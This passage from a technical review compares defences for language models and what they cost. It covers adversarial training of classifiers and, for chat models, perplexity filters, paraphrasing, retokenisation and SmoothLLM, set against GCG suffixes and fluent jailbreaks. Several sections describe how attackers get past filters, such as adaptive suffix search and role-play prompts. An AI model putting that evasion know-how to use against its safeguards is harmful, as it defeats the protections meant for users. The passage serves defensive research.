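FAT perturbs the embeddings, so it needs no synonym set. For each training text, it keeps the perturbation $\delta'$ from the previous epoch. It starts at a small random point in roughly the same direction, takes one gradient step and trains on the result:

$$\delta_0=\frac{u\odot\mathrm{sign}(\delta')}{\sqrt{nd}},\qquad \delta=\delta_0+\alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_0)}{\|g(\delta_0)\|_F}$$

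Here $n$ is the number of words, $d$ is the length of each word's vector, and $u$ is a matrix of random numbers between 0 and 0.05. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so each entry of the starting point has the same sign as in the previous epoch. In the first epoch the signs are random. The starting point is at most 0.05 long and usually about 0.03, so the gradient step, which has length $\alpha = 0.2$, makes up most of the perturbation.

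Yang and colleagues based this design on two observations, each from 1,000 IMDB test texts. They compared the signs of two perturbations entry by entry, where unrelated perturbations would agree on about half the entries. Single-step and multi-step perturbations agreed on more than 90% of entries. Perturbations of the same text in successive epochs of FAT agreed on 77% to 97%. If the entries follow a bell curve, 90% agreement corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees between the perturbations, and 77% to about 41 degrees. Single-step and multi-step searches probably agree because the gradient's direction hardly changes over the short distance they cover.

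The remembered start adds less than the single step. With a random start, FAT scored 67.3% on IMDB under TextFooler, only 3.5 points lower than with the remembered start. On AG News, the random start did slightly better under BERT-Attack and TextBugger. Remembering also takes storage. IMDB has 25,000 training texts averaging 268 words, and BERT represents each token by 768 numbers, which makes about 5 billion entries, or 21 gigabytes at 32 bits each. However, FAT uses only the signs, which would fit into 0.6 gigabytes.

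### Sixty passes per example

In each epoch, PGD with five inner steps needs six backward passes per example and FAT needs two. For $N$ training examples, the totals are

$$\text{PGD: } N\times 10\times(5+1)=60N,\qquad \text{FAT: } N\times 30\times(1+1)=60N$$

On IMDB, both come to 1.5 million backward passes. The comparison also included Flooding-X, which needs no extra passes.

| BERT on IMDB | Passes per example in each epoch | Epochs | Total passes | Accuracy under TextFooler |
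|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 | 10 | 10N | 24.5% |
| Flooding-X | 1 | 10 | 10N | 40.5% |
| FAT | 2 | 10 | 20N | 37.8% |
| PGD, five steps | 6 | 10 | 60N | 26.3% |
| FAT | 2 | 30 | 60N | 70.8% |

After ten epochs each, FAT is 11.5 points ahead of PGD on IMDB, but the two are about level on AG News (37.1% and 37.2%) and on QNLI (29.1% and 28.1%), a dataset for judging whether a sentence answers a question. Training with one step therefore seems about as effective per epoch as training with five. Most of FAT's final lead comes from its next 20 epochs, which add 33 points on IMDB, 25 on AG News and 19 on QNLI.

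FAT can also reuse a perturbation for several epochs. In their 2024 preprint, Yang and colleagues recomputed it only every second or third epoch, which reduces the total for 30 epochs from 60N passes to 45N or 40N. Accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler fell from 70.8% to 68.8% when they recomputed it every second epoch, and to 64.0% when they recomputed it every third. On AG News it fell by only about two points.

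Matching the number of passes only roughly matches training time. In Wang and Lin's timings, PGD takes 4.1 to 10.2 times as long as ordinary training. If FAT takes exactly twice as long as ordinary training, ten epochs of PGD last as long as 20 to 51 epochs of FAT. The choice of 30 epochs is reasonable, but a different implementation could have justified 20.

### Giving PGD more time

Yang and colleagues also trained PGD and both versions of FAT for 10, 20 and 30 epochs on IMDB and plotted accuracy under TextFooler against training time. After 30 epochs, PGD was slightly ahead of FAT with a random start and slightly behind full FAT. If the plot shows the same FAT models as the main results, PGD's accuracy was between 67.3% and 70.8%. By then, PGD had used 180N passes, three times as many as FAT.

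PGD's score of 26.3% is therefore a poor measure of how robust PGD can make a model. FAT's advantage on IMDB is that it reaches nearly the same accuracy with a third of the compute. That is useful to anyone with a fixed amount of compute, but a reader who saw only the main results would probably conclude that single-step training produces much more robust models.

A second time comparison leaves more open. Yang and colleagues trained RoBERTa on IMDB with FAT and with ASCC, the method from the 2021 benchmark that searches the region spanned by a word's synonyms:

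| Approximate training time | ASCC | FAT |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 2.3% | 30.9% |
| 7 hours | 18.3% | 64.9% |
| 10 hours | 51.9% | 74.4% |

FAT leads throughout, but ASCC gained almost 34 points in the last three hours, while FAT gained fewer than ten. ASCC was still improving rapidly when the experiment ended and might have caught up with a longer run, so these results don't show which method is better for a developer with more time.

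### Copied scores and short runs

For BERT on IMDB and AG News, Yang and colleagues copied the scores for fine-tuning and all four competing defences from the paper that introduced Flooding-X. On QNLI, they copied all of these except TAVAT's. They followed that paper's code, but because they copied the scores, they didn't control for differences in the random seed, the sample of test texts and possibly the attack's settings. FAT's scores come from 800 random test texts per dataset.

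One copied figure, the 97.5% clean accuracy of Flooding-X with BERT, looks odd. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 95.0%, so Flooding-X would have halved the error rate. When Yang and colleagues ran Flooding-X themselves with RoBERTa, both methods had a clean accuracy of 95.5%.

The RoBERTa experiment is also the best check on the main results, since Yang and colleagues ran every method themselves. The figures show accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler:

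| | BERT, baselines copied | RoBERTa, all methods rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 24.5% | 14.5% |
| PGD | 26.3% | 49.4% |
| TAVAT | 27.6% | 66.8% |
| InfoBERT | 27.4% | 59.0% |
| Flooding-X | 40.5% | 44.8% |
| FAT | 70.8% | 74.4% |

FAT's lead over the best competing defence shrinks from 30.3 points to 7.6, and Flooding-X drops from second place to fifth. Under BERT-Attack, FAT leads TAVAT by only 4.0 points, a gap that could be due to chance with 800 texts. The change of model may explain some of this. But in Wang and Lin's benchmark, RoBERTa gained less than BERT from PGD and TAVAT under TextFooler, so it is hard to see why it should gain so much more here.

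Copying does not explain all of FAT's lead, however. Yang and colleagues ran the baselines themselves with BERT on DBpedia, a dataset with 14 topic categories. FAT scored 92.0% under TextFooler, compared with 66.5% for PGD and 28.6% for Flooding-X.

Flooding-X also had much less compute than FAT. Its ten epochs use 10N passes, and with as many passes as FAT it could have trained for 60 epochs. When both train for ten epochs, Flooding-X beats FAT on IMDB and AG News with half the passes. Yang and colleagues matched FAT's training time to PGD's, so the comparison between those two is fair in compute, but FAT still had six times as many passes as the strongest baseline in the BERT results.

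FAT's lead over Flooding-X is smaller under other attacks too. Under GBDA, a white-box attack that uses gradients to find replacement words, FAT keeps 46.8% accuracy on IMDB compared with 40.0% for Flooding-X, but Flooding-X is ahead by 5.5 points on QNLI. Under MAYA, which also rephrases whole sentences, accuracy on IMDB falls to 8.8% for FAT and 9.3% for Flooding-X, so neither method helps much once the attacker can rewrite sentences.

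### When to stop training each method

Training every method for the same number of epochs compares them after they have seen the data equally often. On IMDB, PGD and FAT have similar results after 30 epochs, but this comparison does not account for PGD needing three times the compute. Giving each method the same number of passes through the model corrects for that, but it could force a method to keep training after it has stopped improving.

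The effect of training Flooding-X for 60 epochs is hard to predict. The method keeps changing the weights even after the loss reaches the chosen level, so extra epochs could still make a difference. However, longer ordinary training did not help Raina and colleagues' undefended DeBERTa. Zhu and Rao (2023), in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, also found that the loss on attacked test texts rises as adversarial training continues, which they attribute to the model memorising the attacked training texts. Accuracy can still improve while the loss rises, because a few very confident mistakes can raise the average loss. In the FAT preprint, accuracy under TextFooler rose with training up to 30 epochs on all three datasets and then fell slightly on IMDB.

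The fairest rule is probably to set a maximum number of passes and stop training each method where it does best on validation texts under attack. Flooding-X could then use all 60N passes or stop at 10N. Yang and colleagues already did something similar for FAT, trying 10, 20, 30 and 40 epochs before settling on 30. They mention no separate validation texts for this choice, and they based it on results against TextFooler, one of the attacks in the main comparison. They also chose the step length this way, but that matters less because FAT beat all the copied baselines at every length they tried, from 0.1 to 1.0.

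Finding the best stopping point takes a lot of compute. TextFooler averaged 2,574 queries per IMDB text against FAT, so testing one saved model on 800 texts takes about 2.1 million forward passes. The 30-epoch training run takes 1.5 million forward and 1.5 million backward passes, equivalent to about 4.5 million forward passes if a backward pass takes twice the compute of a forward pass. Testing three saved models would therefore take more compute than training. A smaller validation sample would reduce the compute needed but make the choice of stopping point noisier.

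### Why scores from different papers cannot go in one table

Published scores differ even for the undefended model. BERT's accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler was 1.6% in one of Si and colleagues' experiments, 10.3% in the 2021 benchmark and 13.6% in Jin and colleagues' paper. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* reports an attack success rate of 85.0% and a clean accuracy of 94.0%, which imply an accuracy under attack of about 14%. Yang and colleagues copied a score of 24.5%.

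The benchmark's attack could change at most 10% of the words and averaged 488 queries per text. The attack that produced the 24.5% figure averaged 1,533 queries and still failed more often. The two attacks clearly ran under different conditions, although both papers call them TextFooler.

A merged table would be misleading. PGD's IMDB scores of 26.0% in the benchmark and 26.3% in the results Yang and colleagues copied look like a successful replication, but PGD raised accuracy by 15.7 points in the benchmark and by only 1.8 points in the copied results. A merged table would also put FreeLB++, which scored 45.3% in the benchmark, 4.8 points ahead of Flooding-X at 40.5%, although the two were never tested against the same attack.

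Subtracting each paper's undefended score doesn't make results from different papers comparable, because the gain from a defence also depends on the strength of the attack. A very weak attack causes little loss of accuracy for a defence to recover, and a very strong one may defeat every model. The only reliable way to add a method to an existing table is to rerun both it and at least one method from the table under the same attack. If the rerun reproduces the table's score for the old method, the other scores in the table are more credible too.

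### Cheaper searches over real text

FAT saves time by searching in embedding space. Simplifying the inner attack can also speed up training on real text. An early example is A2T, the word-substitution attack from *Towards Improving Adversarial Training*. TextFooler finds the important words by deleting each one in turn and rerunning the model, which can take hundreds of forward passes for a long review. A2T ranks all the words with one forward and one backward pass. It also uses a smaller model to check that the altered text keeps its meaning. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 17,268 seconds with TextFooler, 8,760 seconds with TextFooler using the faster ranking, and 5,988 seconds with A2T.

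Before each epoch, A2T training attacks training texts until it has enough altered texts that fool the model to equal 20% of the training set. In a test on IMDB, attacking more of the data did not make the model more robust. The 20% limit saves less time as the model improves, because more attacks fail. With 20,000 training reviews, the target is 4,000 successful attacks. A2T succeeds on 42.9% of test reviews against an undefended BERT, so if training reviews are about as easy to attack, it needs about 9,300 attempts, which take 15 hours at the measured speed. Once training has reduced the success rate to 12.7%, attacking all 20,000 reviews takes 33 hours and yields only about 2,500 altered texts.

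The paper compared A2T training with two kinds of ordinary data augmentation, giving each method about the same number of extra training texts. One kind of augmentation, SSMBA, uses a masked language model to generate variants of the training texts without attacking the classifier. On IMDB, A2T training reduced the A2T attack's success rate from 42.9% to 12.7%, while SSMBA reduced it to 29.5%. When the attack used replacements from a masked language model, SSMBA did slightly better than A2T training, reducing the success rate from 76.6% to 59.6%, compared with 61.7% for A2T training. SSMBA had almost no effect on short film reviews. The methods still used unequal compute, because finding an attacked text takes many more passes than generating a variant.

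Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, made a larger saving with LEAF, which trains CLIP's text encoder to withstand changes to single characters. CLIP is a model that represents images and captions as vectors in the same space. LEAF tries a space at each of 50 random positions in a sentence and keeps the position that moves the sentence's vector furthest from its original value. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the one that moves the vector furthest. Every sentence needs exactly 100 trials, so a GPU can process a whole batch in two rounds. Charmer, the attack LEAF replaces, tries more changes for longer sentences.

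| Inner attack, one epoch of training | Seconds per batch of 128 | Clean accuracy, AG News | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer, 20 positions | 118.19 | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Charmer, 1 position | 15.17 | 76.4% | 60.2% |
| LEAF, 50 trials per round | 3.23 | 76.6% | 59.8% |
| LEAF, 20 trials per round | 1.83 | 76.9% | 58.3% |

The reduction from 118 seconds to two or three compares LEAF with the slow version of Charmer. The faster version gives the same accuracy, and LEAF is about five to eight times as fast as that version. The difference still matters over a full training run. At the speeds measured on a small encoder, the attacks alone for 30 epochs of 80,000 sentences would take about 17 hours with LEAF at 50 trials, 79 hours with the faster Charmer and almost 26 days with the slower one.

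Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried the baseline that takes the least compute, a random change with no search. On a larger encoder, training on random changes raised accuracy under attack by 9.9 points, and training with 50 trials per round raised it by 18.7 points, so more than half of the gain needed no inner attack.

Training on real text instead of altered embeddings may not always be worth the extra effort. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, trained a filter against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. They created attacked training examples either by taking a single gradient step on sentence embeddings or by having a language model write paraphrases, then tested both filters against an attacker that rewrote its instructions in response to each failure. With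 1% of the training weight on attacked examples, the attacker succeeded 4.2% of the time after training on embeddings and 3.8% after training on paraphrases, compared with 8.0% for the original filter. When nobody attacked, the agent completed 49.4% of its tasks with the embedding-trained filter and 50.5% with the paraphrase-trained one, down from 57.6% with the original. The gradient step takes very little compute because only a small network on top of a fixed encoder is trained. The paraphrases need a language model, but Liu and colleagues generated them once and reused them for every training run.

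## Perplexity filters, paraphrasing and retokenisation for chat models

Many studies of chat models still take their baselines from the 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, who tested simple defences against GCG suffixes. They tried three ideas from earlier work on images: detecting attacked inputs, rewriting inputs before the model reads them, and adversarial training. Detection and rewriting did far better than adversarial training. But they did not use GCG in their adversarial training, and the resulting models still complied with most harmful requests even without a suffix, so this comparison is weak evidence about adversarial training in general.

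### Limiting the attacker's computation

Jain and colleagues limit the attacker's computation rather than the size of the change, because nobody inspects a chat model's inputs. The maximum prompt length is too high to be a useful limit. GCG already takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image classifier, so a defence that multiplies that computation further could make many attacks impractical. Researchers also need some limit to simulate an attacker.

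The attacker has a budget of 513,000 model evaluations, the same as in the original GCG experiments, and spends 500 steps optimising a 20-token suffix against two open chat models at once, Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B. That makes 513 evaluations per model at each step, which is consistent with one gradient computation and 512 candidate suffixes.

The attacker's compute budget also indirectly limits the length of the suffix. Each extra token multiplies the number of possible suffixes by the size of the vocabulary, so a search with a fixed budget covers a smaller share of them, and a longer suffix can be worse for the attacker. On images, by contrast, an attacker who is allowed larger changes can do at least as much damage with the same computation.

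Jain and colleagues treat robustness against white-box attackers as an ideal rather than a requirement, and consider the grey-box case more realistic. Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it to stop refusing, and then doesn't need an adversarial suffix.

They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of about 30 phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "illegal". This is a rough measure, because a confused reply that begins with an apology counts as a refusal, as does a harmful reply that mentions in passing that something is illegal.

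### Rejecting improbable text

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a prompt $X$ of $n$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{ppl}(X)=\exp\left(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model predicts the text about as well as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. The filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold, and the gibberish in a GCG suffix raises it.

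Suppose the model gives each token of a request a probability of 1/20 and each token of a suffix a probability of 1/5,000. A ten-token request with a ten-token suffix has a perplexity of $\sqrt{20\times 5000}\approx 316$, so a filter with a threshold of 200 rejects it. If the request has 40 tokens, the same suffix raises the perplexity of the whole prompt only to about 60, and the prompt passes. The windowed version of the filter avoids this dilution by dividing the prompt into stretches of ten tokens and rejecting it if any stretch is too improbable. In this example, the last stretch has a perplexity of 5,000.

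Jain and colleagues calculated perplexity with the model under attack. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. For the windowed filter, they used the highest perplexity of any window in that set. All plain harmful requests therefore pass, and the detection rate measures only how well the filter detects suffixes. To measure false positives, they ran it on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a general test of chat models.

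| | GCG success without the filter | Ordinary requests stopped, plain filter | Ordinary requests stopped, windowed filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon | 70% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT | 12% | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | | 6.3% | 8.9% |

The filter caught every GCG prompt, except that the plain version missed 1% of those for ChatGLM. But the windowed version would also reject about one ordinary request in eleven. If one request in 10,000 carried a suffix, it would stop nearly 900 ordinary requests for every attack. A threshold that passes all of AdvBench probably stops so many ordinary requests because AdvBench consists of short, tidy English sentences, whereas users also send code, lists and text with typing errors.

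Jain and colleagues call that loss untenable and suggest passing suspicious prompts to a second defence instead of rejecting them. A paraphraser used this way would rewrite about 9% of ordinary requests and leave the rest unchanged.

### Rewriting the prompt

A paraphraser is a second language model that rewrites each prompt, ideally keeping the request and removing the adversarial suffix. Jain and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and limited its output to 100 tokens.

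| Attack success | GCG suffix, no defence | GCG suffix, paraphrased | Plain harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect. Removing the suffix could not help much on Alpaca, which complied with 95% of harmful requests that had no suffix. Alpaca's score fell to 88% because GPT-3.5, the paraphraser, sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request, and Alpaca then received the refusal instead of the request. The score therefore depends partly on the paraphraser's own safety training.

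Paraphrasing lowered performance by roughly 10%, or 15% for Guanaco, on AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to judge how often a reply beats one from an older OpenAI model. Some of the loss looks avoidable. GPT-3.5 occasionally answered an instruction instead of paraphrasing it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. The 100-token limit may also have cut off long prompts. *SafeBehavior* (2025), which tested several defences on newer models, also paraphrased with GPT-3.5 but measured no loss on TinyMMLU, a short multiple-choice exam. Paraphrasing may harm exam questions less than open-ended instructions.

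### Splitting the tokens

Retokenisation splits the same text into different tokens. Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single characters or bytes and joins neighbouring pieces according to a fixed list of merges. BPE-dropout skips a random share of these merges, so "studying" may be split into "study" and "ing". An adversarial suffix that relies on an exact sequence of tokens may then stop working.

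Jain and colleagues tried dropout rates from 0.2 to 0.8. A rate of 0.4 worked best for Vicuna and Guanaco:

| Attack success | Suffix, normal tokens | Suffix, dropout 0.4 | Plain request, normal tokens | Plain request, dropout 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 52% | 6% | 11% |
| Guanaco | 95% | 52% | 31% | 33% |
| Falcon | 70% | 78% | 78% | 73% |

The suffix still works about half the time on Vicuna and Guanaco after retokenisation, which therefore protects them much less than paraphrasing does. Retokenisation also makes Vicuna comply with more harmful requests that have no suffix, probably because the model learned to refuse normally tokenised text. Jain and colleagues suggest correcting this by using BPE-dropout during fine-tuning, which would make retokenisation partly a training-time defence. Falcon complies with most harmful requests even without the suffix. The attacker optimised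 the suffix on the other two models, and it does not raise Falcon's compliance rate, so the defence has no effect to remove.

The AlpacaEval win rate fell from 54.4% to 47.6% for Vicuna and from 53.2% to 48.9% for Guanaco. In *SafeBehavior*, a dropout rate of only 0.2 reduced the TinyMMLU score of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.67 to 0.51. High dropout rates can also make the defence look more successful than it is. At a rate of 0.8, Vicuna answered one attacked prompt by apologising that it wasn't sure what the user was asking. This counts as a refusal under the phrase list, although the model may not have understood the prompt.

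### Adversarial training without the attack

GCG took too much compute for Jain and colleagues to run during training, so they fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, the base model of Alpaca, on ordinary instructions mixed with harmful prompts that people had written in an earlier red-teaming project (an organised attempt to provoke harmful replies). The harmful prompts made up 20% of the examples, and the target reply to each of these prompts was a refusal.

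| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Success, plain harmful request | Success, GCG suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions only (Alpaca) | 48.5% | 95% | 96% |
| Harmful prompts mixed in from the start | 45.0% | 94% | 96% |
| Alpaca, then 500 more steps with the mixture | 47.4% | 89% | 95% |

They also tried a version that lowered the probability of the harmful reply. The resulting model repeated "cannot" or "harm" in response to most instructions. It remained unusable when they reduced the share of harmful prompts to 5%, so they report no robustness figures for it.

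This experiment does not test adversarial training proper, because it does not optimise attacks against the model during training. The model trains on a fixed collection of prompts, which look nothing like the optimised suffixes used in the test. This is closer to ordinary safety fine-tuning, with a test of whether refusals carry over to an unfamiliar attack.

Even that test could hardly have shown a benefit, because the trained models still complied with 89% to 94% of plain harmful requests. A model has to refuse a plain request before anyone can measure whether an adversarial suffix changes that. Starting from Vicuna, which already refused about 95% of plain requests, would have been more informative.

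The choice of model also exaggerates the advantage of paraphrasing. Paraphrasing reduced attack success from 79% to 5% on Vicuna, but on Alpaca, the only model in both experiments, attack success was 88% with paraphrasing and 95% with the additional training. GPT-3.5's refusals probably account for much of that seven-point gap.

Training on GCG itself would have taken much more computation. At a batch size of 128, which Jain and colleagues used for the main fine-tuning, 500 training steps include about 12,800 harmful examples. Running a separate 500-step GCG search for each example, against one model, would take more than three billion model evaluations. Later studies that do train on optimised attacks use searches that need less computation.

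### Attackers who know about the defence

Jain and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the perplexity filter and looks for suffixes that are both effective and probable. GCG had difficulty optimising for both. A moderate preference for probable text got almost all suffixes past the plain filter but only about 20% past the windowed one, and a stronger preference made the suffixes ineffective. Ten-token suffixes did better than suffixes of five or 20 tokens. They succeeded 52% of the time without the filter, and 32% passed the windowed filter.

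The paraphraser looked easier to defeat. With full access to a paraphrasing model, Jain and colleagues found a prompt that made it output a chosen attack string exactly. This single example shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it succeeds. They expected the attack to be much harder without access to the paraphraser.

They warned that better text optimisers might change their conclusions, and this has happened for the filter. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) adapted five attacks to its own filter, which calculates perplexity from counts of neighbouring token pairs in a large collection of text and so needs no neural network. The paper also compared this filter with the windowed filter from 2023, using the PRS attack on 50 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B. PRS combines a fixed prompt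 template with a random search for a suffix.

| Filter | Success of adapted PRS | Median FLOPs for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Token-pair counts | 62% | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Windowed, scored by the target model | 62% | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ |

The 2023 filter reduces attack success by 28 points and increases the computation an attack needs about sevenfold. Most of the extra computation comes from running the target model on every candidate suffix to check its perplexity. Boreiko and colleagues nevertheless say that the filter creates a false sense of security, because attackers with enough computing power do just as well against it as against the token-pair filter. By the standard that Jain and colleagues proposed, however, a sevenfold increase is a real benefit. The disagreement is partly about whether limits on attackers' computing power will last.

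The two papers' results probably differ in large part because their filters had different false positive rates. Boreiko and colleagues chose thresholds that let 99.9% of ordinary text through, whereas the 2023 thresholds stopped 6% to 9% of ordinary requests. When Boreiko and colleagues tightened the token-pair filter to let 95% through, PRS struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7B. A stronger attack could explain only part of the difference, since GCG also did well under the permissive threshold. Its success rate on Vicuna-13B fell only from 70% to 60% after they adapted it to the filter.

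The false-positive rate also depends on the users' language. At the permissive threshold, the token-pair filter stopped 0.3% of HarmBench's harmful requests in English, but 29.0% of the same requests in German, 68.7% in Finnish and none in Chinese. The underlying text collection is officially all English. A false-positive rate measured on English instructions could therefore greatly underestimate the rate for an international service.

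### Attacks in fluent language

Many recent attacks use role-play, persuasion or a series of harmless-looking questions instead of a suffix. These prompts have ordinary perplexity without any effort by the attacker to lower it. *Before the Script, Set the Stage* (2026) attacked GLM-4.7 through multi-turn conversations. Its prompts had perplexities between 17 and 80, below the filter's threshold of 175, so the filter blocked none of them. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tried 100 jailbreak prompts from public sources on six open models. A perplexity-based detector flagged none of them at any of five thresholds.

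Paraphrasing has a more basic problem with these attacks, because a good paraphrase preserves a prompt's meaning, and in a role-play or persuasive request the meaning is what makes the attack work. In *Before the Script*, paraphrasing raised attack success from 70.0% to 76.8%. When Pratap and colleagues tested a defence that votes over seven rewrites of each prompt, average attack success rose from 13.3% to 16.0%, although a difference that small could be due to chance. In the 2023 experiment on Vicuna, paraphrasing never turned a failed attack into a successful one.

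Paraphrasing can still help. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) describes an attack on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max whose success rate fell from 86% to 52% when the model paraphrased the prompt before answering it. The attack inserts harmful text in a style that the target model would not produce itself, and paraphrasing probably removes some of that difference in style.

*SafeBehavior* gives the fullest comparison of the three input defences. It tests them against GCG and four attacks that work mainly through wording or format. Papillon evolves prompts automatically, IFSJ supplies examples of compliance, DeepInception wraps the request in nested stories, and PPPI disguises it as a policy file.

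| Attack success | GCG | Papillon | IFSJ | DeepInception | PPPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, undefended | 44% | 34% | 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 22% | 36% | 6% | 78% |
| Paraphrasing | 4% | 30% | 4% | 64% | 78% |
| Retokenisation | 6% | 43% | 6% | 34% | 78% |
| Mistral-7B, undefended | 64% | 24% | 74% | 16% | 62% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 28% | 68% | 14% | 62% |
| Paraphrasing | 12% | 14% | 10% | 20% | 60% |
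| Retokenisation | 18% | 12% | 62% | 10% | 34% |

All three defences work well against GCG, and the perplexity filter works best. Against IFSJ, paraphrasing is clearly better than the filter on both models. Researchers could therefore make either of these two defences rank first by choosing which attacks to test.

The paper reports false-positive rates of 8% with Qwen and 2% with Mistral. This difference is hard to explain because GPT-2 scored the prompts for both models, so the filter should stop the same ordinary requests whichever model it protects. It is also unclear why the filter removes almost all DeepInception successes on Qwen but hardly any on Mistral. Something besides the target model may have differed between the two experiments.

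### One name, several defences

Papers that cite the same baseline often run different versions of it. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) scores prompts with GPT-2 and attributes this to Jain and colleagues, who used the target model instead. *DiffuGuard* (2025) uses LLaMA-2-7B. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) uses the target model but sets the threshold using real chat requests. The "perplexity filter" in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) adds up points for special characters, signs of encoding and mixed scripts, and does not calculate perplexity.

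| | What scores the prompt | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Target model | Highest value in AdvBench |
| *SafeBehavior* | GPT-2 | Highest value in AdvBench |
| *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* | GPT-2 | Highest value among the plain harmful requests |
| *DiffuGuard* | LLaMA-2-7B | A "predefined" value |
| *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* | Target model | 90th percentile of 5,000 chat requests (245 to 536) |
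| Boreiko and colleagues | Token-pair counts | 38,276, which passes 99.9% of ordinary text |
| *Systematic Evaluation* | Hand-written rules | 20 points |

Perplexity thresholds from different scoring models are not directly comparable, because each model assigns its own probabilities. Setting the threshold at the highest value in a dataset also lets a single odd request determine it, and adding more requests can only raise it, making the filter more permissive. A percentile of the perplexities of ordinary requests is more stable and fixes the approximate false-positive rate in advance. In *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* that rate is 10%, which is too high for most services. However, the paper's attack prompts had average perplexities about a fifth of the thresholds, so even this strict filter would miss most of them.

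Results for the filter vary accordingly. In the 2023 paper, it stopped practically all GCG prompts. *SelfGrader* (2026) tested it with Llama-3-8B, and 62% of GCG prompts apparently got through. A new defence that stopped 80% of them would look worse than the filter if compared with the 2023 result, but much better if compared with the *SelfGrader* result.

Paraphrasers vary as well, and the choice affects robustness. *SafeBehavior* and *LightDefense* (2025) kept GPT-3.5, while *Harmful Prompt Laundering* (2025) used GPT-4o. In *Systematic Evaluation* and *For Research Purpose Only*, the target model does its own paraphrasing. A paraphraser with stricter safety training refuses more harmful requests, as GPT-3.5 did in the Alpaca test. A more capable one may reproduce a fluent attack more faithfully. If the target paraphrases for itself, an attacker with access to the target also has access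 to the paraphraser, which removes the secrecy that Jain and colleagues relied on. Comparisons would be easier to interpret if papers reported how often the paraphraser itself refused.

For retokenisation, *SafeBehavior* and *LightDefense* both use a dropout rate of 0.2 and cite Jain and colleagues for it, although 0.4 worked best in the 2023 tests. The lower rate may still be sensible given the loss on TinyMMLU, but neither paper presents it as the result of tuning.

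The studies also differ in the attacker's access to the defence. Pratap and colleagues used fixed prompts from public sources. In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025), the attacker's search runs through the filter or paraphraser, so the attacker can discard whatever the defence blocks and keep what gets through. A defence that looks strong against fixed prompts may do much worse against this kind of search.

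The mix of attacks affects how a trained defence compares with an input filter. *Reasoning-to-Defend* (2025) trains models to reason about the safety of a request while answering it. On GCG prompts, the trained models did about as well as a perplexity filter or better. Averaged over several attacks, the attack success rate against the trained models was around 10%, at least ten percentage points lower than against the baselines. This average favours the trained models more as the share of fluent attacks rises. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows how large that effect can be. With the same filter on the same four models, the average attack success rate was 35.75% for one attack and 0.5% for another.

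False positives now receive less attention than attack success. *SafeBehavior* measured them on 150 borderline requests written by GPT-3. Text from a language model tends to be fluent, so a perplexity filter probably blocks a smaller share of it than of real users' messages. *Systematic Evaluation* tested its filters and paraphraser on ten harmless prompts. A filter that wrongly blocks one ordinary request in ten would make no errors on that test about 35% of the time.

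## Defences whose cost is paid at every query

A perplexity filter adds one pass over each prompt, and a paraphraser adds one rewrite. Other defences that don't change the model's weights add anywhere from a few fixed sentences to nine complete answers per prompt. Three kinds are often used as baselines: SmoothLLM, which has the model answer several altered copies of a prompt and takes a vote among the answers; self-reminders, which are standing instructions to refuse harmful requests; and screening models, which check prompts or answers.

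### Several copies and a vote

GCG suffixes are fragile. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that some kinds of random change to 10% of a suffix's characters reduced attack success to below 1%. Their defence, SmoothLLM, exploits this fragility by applying randomised smoothing to chat models. It makes $N$ copies of the prompt, randomly changes a share $q$ of the characters in each, generates an answer to every copy and judges whether each answer is jailbroken. It then returns one of the jailbroken answers if they make up more than half of the total, and one of the other answers if they don't.

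If each copy independently defeats the attack with probability $\alpha$, the vote fails only when fewer than half of the copies do so. It therefore succeeds with probability

$$P=1-\sum_{k<N/2}\binom{N}{k}(1-\alpha)^{N-k}\alpha^{k}$$

With $\alpha=0.8$, this gives 96% for two copies and 99.4% for ten. With $\alpha=0.4$, it gives 64% for two copies (a tie counts as safe) but only 37% for ten. Extra copies therefore weaken the defence if the attack survives in most of them, as a fluent role-play prompt with a few typing errors probably would.

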